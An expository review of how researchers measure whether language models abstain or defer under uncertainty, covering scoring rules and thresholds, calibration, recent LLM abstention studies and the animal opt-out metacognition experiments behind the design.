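# Measuring when language models abstain or defer under uncertainty

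## What an abstention experiment asks of a model

An abstention experiment gives a language model questions it can decline to answer, and checks whether it declines the ones it would have got wrong. The model may decline by giving a reply such as "I don't know", which earns a fixed number of points, or by handing the question to someone else. Psychologists devised tests of this kind for animals, which cannot say how sure they are.

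Researchers first studied whether language models could judge their own knowledge. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked models built by the AI company Anthropic for the probability that their own answers were true, and trained them to predict which questions they could answer. Research has since shifted to behaviour, testing whether a model abstains or defers when it is likely to be wrong.

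### One trial

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical item, which asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The model can choose Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka or Golden Gate, or it can choose a fifth option and decline to answer. The answer key lists Sugeno as correct.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) told models that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0.4. Applying these points to the four-name question from Kumaran and colleagues is only an illustration, since Kumaran and colleagues stated no points and *I-CALM* listed no options. A model that picks blindly among the four names is right a quarter of the time and loses half a point per question on average, so it should decline. A model with a 90% chance of being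 right can expect 0.8 points from answering, so it should answer. At 70%, answering and declining both earn 0.4 points on average, so 70% is the indifference threshold for this scoring rule.

Zong and colleagues described the points in the prompt but did not use them to update the model. A trial therefore also tests whether a model acts on a reward that is only described to it.

### The vocabulary

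The 0.4 points are a sure alternative, an option whose score does not depend on whether the model's own answer would have been right. A model abstains when it gives no answer and takes the score set for that. It defers when it passes the question to another answerer. In the game Ackerman (2025) devised for *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, for example, a model can leave a question to a teammate whose record it has seen. If the teammate gets 60% right and each correct answer earns the team a point, deferring is worth 0.6 points on average, however little the model knows. An experiment's wording can blur the difference between abstaining and deferring. In one prompt, Kumaran and colleagues described option 5 as seeking the advice of an oracle, but they counted choosing it as an abstention.

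The model must answer on a forced trial, but on a free trial it may answer or take the sure alternative. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the same 1,000 questions under both conditions. When it had to answer, it got 63.7% right. When it could abstain by choosing option 5, it answered 434 questions and abstained on the other 566. Its coverage, the share of questions it chose to answer, was therefore 43.4%. It got 300 of those 434 right, so its selective accuracy, the share correct among the questions it chose to answer, was 69.1%.

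That is a modest gain for so many abstentions. If GPT-4o had kept the same answers in both runs, it would have been right on about 337 of the 566 questions it skipped, or roughly 60%. The figure is approximate because models change some answers from one prompt to the next. Without forced trials, though, there would be no way to estimate how many of the skipped questions the model would have answered correctly. Zong and colleagues get the same information by asking for a best guess after every abstention.

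Confidence is the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. Researchers estimate it from token probabilities (the weight a model puts on each possible next piece of text, say 0.62 on the option number "2"), from a stated rating such as "62%", or from behaviour. Two properties of confidence matter, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual success rate. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that reports 75% confidence over many trials and is right on 75% of them. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, regardless of its overall level. A common measure is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one, where 0.5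 is chance level. For GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, Steyvers and Peters show a value of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions.

A model can have either property without the other. A model that reports 60% confidence on every question and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain because no cut-off could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model instead reports 95% whenever it is right and 90% whenever it is wrong, a cut-off at 92% would separate them perfectly. But the payoffs in the trial above set the cut-off at 70%, so this model would answer every question.

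### An estimate and a comparison

To decide whether to answer, the model estimates its chance of being right and compares that estimate with a threshold. Kumaran and colleagues take this account from research on human and animal decisions. They use it to describe what the system does, without claiming that a network contains two separate modules. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) adds the precondition that abstaining must be an available reply.

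A model can correctly compare its confidence with the threshold and still make a bad choice if its confidence estimate is wrong. For example, a model that is 90% confident on every question but right only half the time will follow the 70% rule, answer every question and average zero points, when abstaining would have earned 0.4 points each time. Stating the payoffs does not fix this. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, a scoring rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model estimates its probability of success accurately.

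A model can also give a usable estimate of its confidence but fail to compare it with the threshold for answering. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found both unusable estimates and missing comparisons in one experiment. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer carried a penalty that they varied up to 100 points. They then recalculated each model's score as if an outside rule had applied the right threshold to its stated confidence. The figures below are for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, at penalties of 10 and above, with scores rescaled for the size of the penalty. A model that always abstained would have scored 0.

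| Model | Mean stated confidence | Score from its own choices | Score with the threshold applied from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |

For GPT-5 nano, almost the whole loss came from the comparison. Penalties of 10 or more call for confidence above 90%, and the model averaged 51%, so it reached a score near zero mostly by abstaining, which does not show that its confidence was especially good. Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered some of its loss but still ended far below zero, because it was highly confident on questions it mostly got wrong and no rule applied to those confidence values could have corrected that.

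This argument has a weakness, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The confidence a model states may not be the estimate it acts on, so a model that seems to compare its confidence with the threshold incorrectly could be correctly comparing a different, unstated estimate. Moon removed this ambiguity by giving the models the probability to use. He showed each model its own earlier answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, stated a threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At a probability of 70%, the model should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. On a scale where strict rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 model versions he tested averaged 0.037. A model that responded gradually to the threshold would also score well below 1, though Moon's example of such a response still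 scores 0.22.

Moon worked alone and tested small open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from four related training recipes, so the result should not be assumed to hold for the largest systems. GPT-4o did abstain more often as Kumaran and colleagues raised the threshold in its instructions. Moon's test does establish that a model can fail to compare an estimate with a threshold even when it is given the estimate. When only the comparison fails, a developer can apply the threshold outside the model, but this does not help when the estimate itself fails.

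### Other reasons for not answering

Models can decline to answer for reasons other than doubt about their own knowledge. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), uses "abstention" for every case of declining to answer and groups the cases by whether the reason lies in the query, the model's knowledge or human values. The abstention experiments discussed here, like the trial above, concern only the model's knowledge. Zong and colleagues call this kind epistemic abstention and restrict it to questions with a verifiable answer.

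A request for instructions to make a nerve agent falls under human values. The model may know the answer, so its refusal doesn't show how confident it is. A question about the brand of Napoleon's telephone has a false premise, and the right response is the same for every model and person. For the question about the Rosenblatt Award, the right response depends on who is answering, because a model should decline only if it hasn't learned the fact.

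How an experimenter can mark the replies depends on why the model should abstain. If a question is harmful or unanswerable, an answer key can record in advance that the model should abstain, and Wen and colleagues build several of their measures on such labels. If the model should abstain because it doesn't know the answer, the correct label varies from model to model, so the experimenter instead needs the answers the model gives when it isn't allowed to abstain.

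Experiments do not always separate these kinds of abstention. When Kumaran and colleagues first offered option 5, they warned in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although every question had one. A model that chose 5 may have doubted its knowledge, or it may have believed the warning and suspected that no option was correct. (Their later prompt, which states thresholds, omits the warning.) Grading has the same ambiguity, so the instructions for the automated judge in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) provide three labels: "answer", "abstain" and "unanswerable". A reply that declines by claiming the question lacks sufficient information is labeled "unanswerable" even if the question was answerable.

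### Why a choice, and what it leaves open

Ackerman argues that language models can produce convincing introspection by matching patterns in the human writing they learn from, much of it by people describing their own minds. Asking a model how sure it is would therefore be simpler than running an abstention experiment, but less informative. A model could answer almost any question about an obscure prize with a sentence like "I'm fairly sure it was Sugeno, but I'd check", and it faces no consequence for saying so.

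A choice between answering and a sure alternative is harder to fake than a confidence rating, because each choice affects the score. A model that has only picked up the human habit of hedging about obscure prizes will abstain on obscure questions it could have answered and answer familiar-sounding ones incorrectly, and both errors lose points. Ackerman's game also doesn't reward the model for producing a confidence rating, so its confidence can show only in which questions it chooses to answer itself.

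Good choices about when to abstain still do not prove that a model's choices depend on what it knows. They may depend on a surface cue, such as the question's topic or length, that suggests difficulty. Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022 that a model trained to predict which questions it can answer could be learning how hard questions are in general. As a partial check, they compared two models of similar ability that had been trained on different data. Each was slightly better at predicting its own knowledge than the other's.

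Ackerman statistically removed the influence of surface cues, then measured how strongly a model's choices were still linked to its correctness on an earlier test. Across 17 models and four question sets, the strongest link was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. He also had models estimate what share of college-educated people would know each answer. Together with the visible features of the questions, these estimates often predicted the decision to defer at least as well as the model's earlier correctness did. A model's choices can therefore also reflect imitation, if it defers wherever a person would be expected to.

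*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a stricter standard for claiming introspection, requiring a model to judge its own state better than another model can from the same outside information. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence of this ability. A model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their verdicts matched their own internal probabilities no better than other models' probabilities.

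Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider even this advantage insufficient. They require that the model represent its own states as states. They point out that a simple rule that prints a warning whenever some internal quantity passes a limit could report tampering reliably without monitoring anything in that sense. In an abstention experiment, the equivalent would be a few lines of code that choose option 5 whenever the probability of the best option drops below 0.7. With well-calibrated probabilities, this program would do very well. It might satisfy a user who only wants fewer wrong answers, but nobody would credit it with introspection. Singh and colleagues note that behavioural evidence that animals monitor their uncertainty faced the same objection, and that progress there required neural evidence as well.

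## The animal experiments behind the design

In 1995 the psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues trained a bottlenosed dolphin to classify tones as high or low, and gave it a third response that let it skip the classification. The dolphin chose the third response more often as the tones got closer to the boundary between the two categories, as Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti report in *Metacognition in animals* (2009). The question was whether the dolphin had noticed that it was unsure, which would be an example of metacognition, or awareness of one's own mental states. Later experiments kept the third response but varied the species, the task, the reward for opting out and when the option appeared.

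### How the animals could opt out

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested memory instead of perception. Two monkeys each studied an image on a touch screen, waited, and then chose between two icons. One icon led to a memory test, in which the monkey had to find the studied image among three distractors, so guessing succeeded 25% of the time. A correct choice earned a peanut, and a wrong one earned nothing. The other icon skipped the test and always gave the monkey a less preferred food. Hampton also included forced trials, in which the monkey had to take the test.

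*Play It Again* (Foote, 2010) describes two further checks that Hampton made. On some trials he showed no image, so the monkeys had nothing to remember. From the first session on, they declined the test more often on these trials than on normal ones. He also varied the delay, and as it grew, the monkeys became less accurate and declined more often.

Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal adapted this procedure for rats in 2007. A rat heard a burst of noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds, then poked its nose into one of two lit openings to take or decline a test. If it took the test, two levers appeared, and it pressed one to classify the noise as short or long. On a third of the trials, it could only take the test. The noise had eight possible durations, and the hardest to classify were the two nearest the middle, 3.62 seconds (short) and 4.42 seconds (long). A correct press earned 6 pellets,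 a wrong press earned none, and declining earned 3, as Crystal recounts in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* (2019).

Those rewards gave a rat little reason to decline. Guessing blindly between two levers earns 3 pellets on average, the same as declining, so a rat that can tell anything about the noise does better by taking the test. *Metacognition in the Rat*, a blog post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point and suggests that it explains why five of the eight rats took the test almost every time. Foote and Crystal thought those five had failed to learn what the openings did. The evidence for monitoring therefore comes from the other three rats. The blog post estimates from the published charts that they declined 15%, 70% and 45% of trials with the hardest durations, and 0%, 40% and 20% of trials with the easiest.

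Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007) let rhesus monkeys bet on answers they had already given. A monkey saw six sample pictures and then nine pictures at once, only one of which had been among the six. It touched the picture it took to be the sample and then chose one of two icons. The high-confidence icon earned a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if wrong, while the low-confidence icon earned a small reward either way. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of information seeking in an Arctic fox, reports that the monkeys chose the high-confidence icon more often after correct answers than after errors. Because the monkey answers on every trial, the experimenter can check whether the answers it declined to bet on were wrong.

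Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, also offered the sure alternative late, but before the monkey had answered. Two monkeys watched a patch of moving dots for 100 to 900 milliseconds and, after a delay, reported the overall direction by looking at one of two targets. Kiani and Shadlen made the task harder by shortening the display or reducing the share of dots that moved together. A correct choice earned a drink, while a wrong one earned nothing and led to a brief time-out. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots had vanished, and looking at it earned about 80% of the full reward for certain. The monkey did not know during the display whether this sure target would appear, so it had to work out the direction every time. If we ignore the small effect of the time-out, a monkey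 maximising its reward should have taken the sure target whenever its chance of being right was below 80%.

The behaviour also appears outside mammals. *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* (Watson, 2024) lists Perry and Barron's honeybee experiment among those that found signs of metacognition in animals allowed to opt out. The bee result may mean that many animals monitor their own uncertainty, or that an animal can pass the test by simpler means.

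### The two signatures

Researchers check whether the animal declines more often as trials get harder, and whether it is more accurate on the trials it chose to take than on forced trials of equal difficulty.

The pattern in accuracy is the stronger evidence, because an animal can learn to decline hard trials just by learning which kinds of trial tend to go badly. Suppose an animal gets 90% of memory trials right after a short delay and 60% after a long one, and learns to decline half of the long-delay trials. If its choices depend only on the length of the delay, the long-delay trials it takes are no easier for it than the ones it skips, so it still gets 60% of them right. With equal numbers of short and long delays, its overall accuracy still rises from 75% to 80%, because it takes fewer hard trials. Researchers therefore have to compare free and forced trials at the same difficulty.

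Pigeons behave much like this imaginary animal. They decline more memory tests as the delay lengthens, but are no more accurate on the tests they choose to take than on forced ones. Jozefowiez and colleagues note that researchers usually explain this by saying the length of the delay controls the pigeons' choices. One of Hampton's two monkeys showed the same pattern when he varied the delay.

An animal can be more accurate on free trials of equal difficulty only if it responds to something that varies from trial to trial and is related to its chance of success. At almost all motion strengths and durations, Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys were more accurate when the sure target appeared and they ignored it than when it did not appear. The same was true on a subset of trials that repeated identical dot patterns, so the monkeys could not have used differences in the dots to decide which of those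 trials to skip. A later experiment with two monkeys and the same kind of sure target, *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, found both signatures again.

The accuracy gap in the rats is harder to interpret because it seems too large. On the hardest durations, the three rats got about 75% right when they were free to decline and just under 50% when they had to answer. They declined about 43% of those trials on average. For their forced accuracy to fall to 50%, they would have had to get only about 17% right on the tests they would otherwise have declined, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Skipping doubtful trials is unlikely to produce such a gap by itself. With only three animals, the gap may be due to chance, or, as *Metacognition in the Rat* suggests, the missing option may have disturbed the rats on forced trials.

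### The associative objection

An animal might show both signatures without monitoring its uncertainty. If opting out earns food, the animal may learn to favour that response for the food. If errors bring a time-out, it may learn to avoid the stimuli that led to errors. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) describes another possibility, response competition, in which an animal that has no answer is only weakly drawn to the main responses and opts out by default.

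In 2008 Smith, who had led the dolphin study, and three colleagues built a formal model to show that simple learning could be enough to produce opting out. In the model, the same stimulus gives the simulated animal a somewhat different impression on each trial. Each main response has a strength that is highest for the stimulus used to train it and falls off exponentially as the impression moves away from that stimulus. Opting out has a low strength, which stays constant because the reward for opting out is the same whatever the stimulus. The animal makes whichever response is strongest.

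Near either end of the range, one of the main responses is strongest. In the middle, both are weak and opting out is strongest, so the animal declines hard trials more often. It is also more accurate when it is free to decline, because impressions in the middle would have led to most of its errors. Crystal points out that the model produces these results without assuming that the animal knows it is unsure.

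Jozefowiez and colleagues reached a similar result from the value of the rewards. In their model a rat perceives the logarithm of a noise's duration with random error of standard deviation σ. Given a perceived value *x*, the expected payoff of pressing the "short" lever is

Q(short | x) = P(short | x) · 6^c

where P(short | *x*) is the probability that the noise was short, calculated by Bayes' theorem, and 6 is the number of pellets for a correct press. The expected payoff of the "long" lever has the same form, and declining is worth 3^c. The exponent *c* describes the rat's attitude to risk. If *c* is below 1, six pellets are worth less than twice as much to the rat as three. The simulated rat always takes the option with the highest payoff.

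With *c* equal to 1, the model never declines, because one of the two levers always has at least a 50% chance of being correct. Explaining the declines therefore required assuming that rats dislike risk. The best fit used *c* = 0.46, which raises the indifference threshold from 50% to 0.5^0.46, or about 73%. Rats may not be averse to risk in this setting, however, since Foote and Crystal cited evidence that rats in a similar situation prefer risk.

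The best fit also used σ = 0.38. With these two values, the simulated rat declines whenever a noise seems to last between about 3.1 and 5.1 seconds. The table shows its behaviour for the four short noises, and the results for the long ones mirror it.

| Actual duration | Declined when free to | Correct on forced trials | Correct on tests freely taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 s | 11% | 97% | 99% |
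| 2.44 s | 23% | 90% | 97% |
| 2.97 s | 37% | 78% | 88% |
| 3.62 s | 47% | 60% | 66% |

The simulated rat declines more often as the noises get harder to classify. At every duration, it is more accurate on tests it chooses to take than on tests it is forced to take. The real rats showed this advantage only at the hardest durations. Jozefowiez and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but consider it irrelevant to their aim, which was to show that a model without metacognition can meet both criteria.

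The model initially fit the results of memory tests less well. When the simulated animal relied only on its fading memory of the stimulus, it declined more often at first as the delay lengthened and then less often, whereas Hampton's monkeys kept declining more. Jozefowiez and colleagues removed this discrepancy by letting the simulated animal also use the length of the delay. Hampton's monkeys had only 100 trials with the new delays, perhaps too few to learn what each one implied, but Jozefowiez and colleagues argue that both monkeys had already trained extensively with two delays and could have generalised from those.

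The model contains a quantity that many researchers would call confidence, P(short | *x*). A rat that felt unsure whenever a noise seemed to last between 3.1 and 5.1 seconds, and declined for that reason, would make exactly the choices in the table. A good fit between the model and the data therefore shows that the choices can be explained without a feeling of uncertainty, but not that the animal has no such feeling.

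### Replies to the objection

Some experimenters held back all rewards and time-outs until the end of a set of trials to prevent animals from learning which stimuli lead to errors. An animal that receives several outcomes together has difficulty linking any one of them to a particular stimulus and response. In other experiments, the uncertain response earned no food and only brought up the next trial, so direct reward could not make it attractive. Monkeys still used it mainly on hard trials.

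Neither change convinces Crystal, who thinks the 2008 response-strength model can account for these results too. Jozefowiez and colleagues question the need to remove the reward. They imagine a person who can take a test that pays 100 dollars for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, or decline it and get nothing. Even someone who knows that they don't know the answer has no reason to decline. An unrewarded uncertain response makes sense only if it avoids a penalty, such as a time-out after an error, and then the animal still gains by choosing it.

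Transfer to new tasks is harder for the associative account to explain. An animal that has only learned to avoid certain stimuli should not opt out sensibly in a task where those stimuli never appear. Jozefowiez and colleagues can explain transfer when the new stimuli vary along the same dimension as the old ones, such as brightness or duration, because the animal can still compare the expected payoffs. But Kornell, Son and Terrace trained monkeys to bet on perceptual judgments, and the monkeys then bet appropriately on a memory task. Jozefowiez and colleagues concede that their model may have difficulty with this result, but add that its failure would count only against their model and would not establish metacognition. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, extended the approach by using several generalization tests to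 examine whether monkeys decline when their memory is weak.

Experimenters can reduce response competition by separating the decision to opt out from the answer. Hampton's monkeys decided whether to opt out before they saw the four images, and Kornell and colleagues' monkeys placed bets after answering. Subias and colleagues describe another check that varies the size of the prize. In one common task, an ape or monkey searches for food hidden in one of several tubes and may bend down to look inside before choosing. If it looks only because no tube attracts it strongly, a better prize should make it more eager to grab a tube and less likely to look, but apes and macaques did not behave that way.

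### What remains disputed

Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own cognitive processes, and that simple associative learning cannot fully explain their behaviour. They consider the evidence on capuchin monkeys unclear. Hampton (2019) also concludes that monkeys are sometimes metacognitive, and thinks that some of this ability relies on introspection.

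Crystal rejects the appeal to consensus. In 2009, Crystal and Foote had already concluded in *Metacognition in animals* that low-level mechanisms were sufficient to explain the data from existing methods, including their own experiment with rats. Ten years later, Crystal asked researchers to express what metacognition would add as a computational model, and then to look for experiments in which that model and the simpler ones predict different choices. This seems reasonable, because an animal that feels uncertain and one that doesn't could produce the same results.

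The rat research shows how hard it is to design such an experiment. For her dissertation, Foote let rats choose to hear a noise again before classifying it, and on some trials she forced them to. If rats ask for a repeat when they are in a poor state to answer, the repeats they choose should come mostly from those moments, while forced repeats should come from good and bad moments alike. Accuracy on hard noises should then be higher after forced repeats, and it was. Foote concluded in 2010 that the data documented metacognition in rats. In a later account that *Metacognition in the Rat* quotes, she and Crystal called the pattern mixed and said it did not support metacognition in rats.

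Brain recordings show that an animal has information about its chance of success before it can use that information. Kiani and Shadlen recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal cortex, an area where neurons signal planned eye movements. A neuron's firing rate rose when the monkey was choosing the target that the neuron responds to and fell when it was choosing the opposite one. When the rate stayed in between, the monkey was more likely to take the sure target later in the trial. This correlation was present even before the sure target appeared and across repetitions of identical dot patterns.

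Kiani and Shadlen concluded that the same neurons represent both the decision and the degree of certainty about it. In their account, the accumulated evidence and the time taken to decide together determine the odds of being right, and the monkey opts out when its expected chance of success is too low. Jozefowiez and colleagues use a very similar calculation to argue that metacognition is unnecessary, but they call the result an expected payoff rather than certainty. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an animal must also recognise its own state for its behaviour to count as metacognition, and a record of its choices provides little evidence on that question.

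Subias and colleagues cite other studies that come closer to separating the two. In monkeys with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, the ability to judge a memory or perception could fail while the memory or perception itself remained, so an animal could know something and still behave as if it did not. Subias and colleagues also warn against setting a stricter standard for animals than for people. Humans may rely on external cues when they judge their own knowledge, so an animal's use of such cues does not by itself rule out metacognition.

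### When monitoring pays

An animal that can monitor its uncertainty may do just as well without doing so. Watson simulated the evolution of individuals that each chose 100 times between attempting a task and taking a sure payoff of 1. Success at the task earned a reward *R* and failure earned nothing, so attempting it was worthwhile only when the chance of success exceeded 1/*R*.

For each decision, the model drew the true chance of success from a beta distribution with mean μ. A parameter φ set how much this chance varied. At φ = 1 the chance was often close to 0 or 1, and at φ = 20 it stayed near the mean. Each individual inherited a level of metacognition *M* between 0 and 1 and a bias *B* between −1 and 1. It estimated its chance of success with a random error of standard deviation 1 − *M*, added its bias, and attempted the task if the result, multiplied by *R*, was greater than 1. Metacognition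 reduced an individual's lifetime payoff by *cM*, with *c* between 5 and 20. Individuals with higher payoffs left more offspring, which inherited both traits with small mutations.

Metacognition evolved mainly when the chance of success varied widely. Suppose μ is 0.5 and *R* is 2, so that always attempting the task and never attempting it both yield about 100 over a lifetime. By Watson's equations, an individual that knew its exact chance of success would gain about 32 more than this at φ = 1, where the chance varies widely. That exceeds even the highest cost of metacognition, 20. At φ = 20, where the chance varies little, the individual would gain only about 9 more, so metacognition would be a net loss at any cost of 10 or above.

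Hard tasks with large rewards favoured metacognition even more strongly. With a mean chance of 25% and a reward of 4, always attempting and never attempting again earn the same on average, but an individual that spots the unusually easy cases can gain more from each. Perfect knowledge would add about 51 at φ = 1 and about 15 at φ = 20. Watson found that metacognition evolved under nearly all values of variability and cost in this setting, and that this was the only setting where it consistently evolved at the highest cost.

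A fixed bias was enough when difficulty hardly varied. Individuals evolved to attempt consistently easy tasks and avoid consistently hard ones, without estimating anything. When tasks were easy and well rewarded, moderate metacognition sometimes evolved alongside a bias towards attempting them, which surprised Watson because the bias tends to override the estimate. In further simulations, he held metacognition constant at each of several levels and let only the bias evolve. Average payoffs were roughly the same at every level, so there was little selection for any particular level.

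The model assumes that opting out can be a valid measure of metacognition, so it cannot be used to rebut the associative objection. Watson notes that the results would probably be the same if individuals were estimating the size of the reward instead of their own chance of success, which would less clearly be metacognition. He also tentatively suggests why capuchins often fail opt-out tests that other primates pass but do better on other kinds of test. If their ancestors often faced easy, rewarding tasks, a habit of trying regardless would have served them well, and a capuchin that rarely opts out in the laboratory may be following that habit even if it can tell when it is unsure.

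## Setting the payoffs so that abstaining is sometimes right

In Watson's simulation, attempting a task was worthwhile only when the chance of success exceeded 1/*R*. Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys should have taken the sure target whenever their chance of being right fell below 80%. The same rule gives both thresholds and determines when a language model should abstain.

### The rule

Suppose a correct answer earns *R* points, a wrong answer loses *L* points and abstaining earns *s* points. If the model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering is worth *pR* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. The model should answer when this is at least *s*:

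pR − (1 − p)L ≥ s

Moving the terms without *p* to the right gives *p*(*R* + *L*) ≥ *s* + *L*, so the model should answer when

p ≥ (s + L) / (R + L)

The right-hand side is the indifference threshold, *t*. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) credits the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on recognition systems that can reject an input.

Many experiments give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty λ for a wrong answer. With *R* = 1, *s* = 0 and *L* = λ, the threshold becomes λ / (1 + λ). To get a particular threshold *t*, an experimenter can set the penalty to *t* / (1 − *t*), which is 3 for a threshold of 75%. The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%. Its own formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 would set the threshold at 67%.

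The table applies the rule to several sets of payoffs. The last column shows a model's average score when it guesses at random among four choices.

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold | Blind guess among four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | +0.25 |
| +1 | −1/3 | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 50% | −0.50 |
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | −0.50 |
| +1 | −3 | 0 | 75% | −2.00 |
| +1 | −9 | 0 | 90% | −6.50 |

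With payoffs of +1/0/0, abstaining is never better than answering, as in the 100-dollar test that Jozefowiez and colleagues imagined.

On average, answering scores (*R* + *L*)(*p* − *t*) points more than abstaining, so the loss from a wrong choice between them grows with the distance between the model's chance of being right, *p*, and the threshold, *t*. Under +1/−1/+0.4, a model with a 72% chance of being right loses only 0.04 points by abstaining. Under +1/−9/0, a model with a 50% chance loses 4 points by answering. Wang and colleagues divide such losses by 1 + λ before comparing penalties, because otherwise a large penalty would make the same misjudgment look worse.

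### Blind guessing

A blind guess among four choices earns *R*/4 − 3*L*/4 on average, which is zero when *L* is a third of *R*. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) uses this break-even point, +3/−1, to separate low-risk payoffs from high-risk ones. Its low-risk settings are +4/−1 and +8/−1, its high-risk settings are +1/−4 and +1/−8, and refusing always scores 0.

On a four-choice question, a penalty of one third of a point removes the average gain from blind guessing but still rewards guessing with partial knowledge. If a model can rule out one choice, its chance of guessing correctly rises to one third, and a guess earns 1/9 of a point on average. An experimenter who wants the model to abstain unless it is fairly sure therefore needs a much larger penalty.

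Open questions have no list of choices, so a blind guess is usually worth far less. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different dates for the birthday of the researcher Adam Kalai, all of them wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Under +1/0/0, guessing still has a positive expected score, but a penalty of 1/364 for a wrong answer would cancel the expected gain.

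### Different payoffs with the same threshold

Multiplying all three payoffs by the same positive number does not change the threshold, and neither does adding the same number to all of them. Suppose an experimenter multiplies every payoff by *a* and then adds *b*. A correct answer now earns *aR* + *b*, abstaining earns *as* + *b*, and a wrong answer earns −*aL* + *b*, which is a loss of *aL* − *b*. The new threshold is

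(as + b + aL − b) / (aR + b + aL − b) = a(s + L) / a(R + L) = (s + L) / (R + L)

The payoffs +1/−1/+0.4 are therefore equivalent to +10/−10/+4. Adding 1 to the original payoffs and halving the results gives +1/0/+0.7, which has no penalty for a wrong answer. In the same way, a penalty of 3 with 0 points for abstaining is equivalent to no penalty with 0.75 points for abstaining.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, used this equivalence to offer a reward for abstaining rather than a penalty for errors, because the incentive is easier to see. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. In a small check, penalties gave similar performance.

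If a model is trying to maximise its average score but abstains more often under +1/−1/+0.4 than under +1/0/+0.7, the difference is a framing effect, because the model is responding to how the experimenter describes the choice instead of what the options are worth. A risk-averse agent, however, could change its threshold without making a mistake. For example, the risk-averse simulated rat of Jozefowiez and colleagues had a threshold of 73% for payoffs of 6, 0 and 3 pellets, which would fall to about 55% if the experimenter added 6 free pellets to every outcome. Experimenters can make it easier to distinguish framing effects from risk aversion by stating the goal, as Wu and colleagues did when they told models to score as high as possible.

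### Payoffs that test only comprehension

Some payoffs make the same choice right for every question. If the threshold is 0 or lower, the model should always answer, and if it is 1 or higher, the model can always abstain without loss. Trials with these payoffs test whether the model understands them, but not whether it can tell what it knows, because it can choose correctly without estimating its chance of being right.

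Wu and colleagues included a scoring scheme in which a model should never refuse, with +1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a refusal. They also included one in which a model has no reason to answer, with −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or a refusal.

The two low-risk settings, with thresholds of 20% and 11%, have the same limitation. If a model's probabilities for four choices add up to 100%, its best choice must have at least a 25% chance by its own estimate, so it should answer every question in both settings. On an open-ended question, its best answer could have only a 5% chance, so a 20% threshold would sometimes call for abstaining.

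Wu and colleagues also built a comprehension check that requires no knowledge. In this "pure gambling" task, the model either chooses blindly among four options, such as boxes, or declines, under the same payoffs. They measured how often each model declined across 100 versions of the prompt. Under 0/−1/0, models that had refused only 6% to 42% of hard science questions declined 93% to 99% of the gambles, so they could evidently follow the payoffs when they had no question to answer. If a model had failed this check, its choices on real questions would have been weak evidence of its confidence.

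### Handing the question to someone else

When a model can defer, the value of the sure alternative depends on how good the other answerer is. Suppose the other answerer is right with probability *q*, the team gains *R* or loses *L* whoever answers, and asking costs *c* points. Deferring is then worth *qR* − (1 − *q*)*L* − *c*. Comparing this with *pR* − (1 − *p*)*L* shows that the model should answer when

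p ≥ q − c / (R + L)

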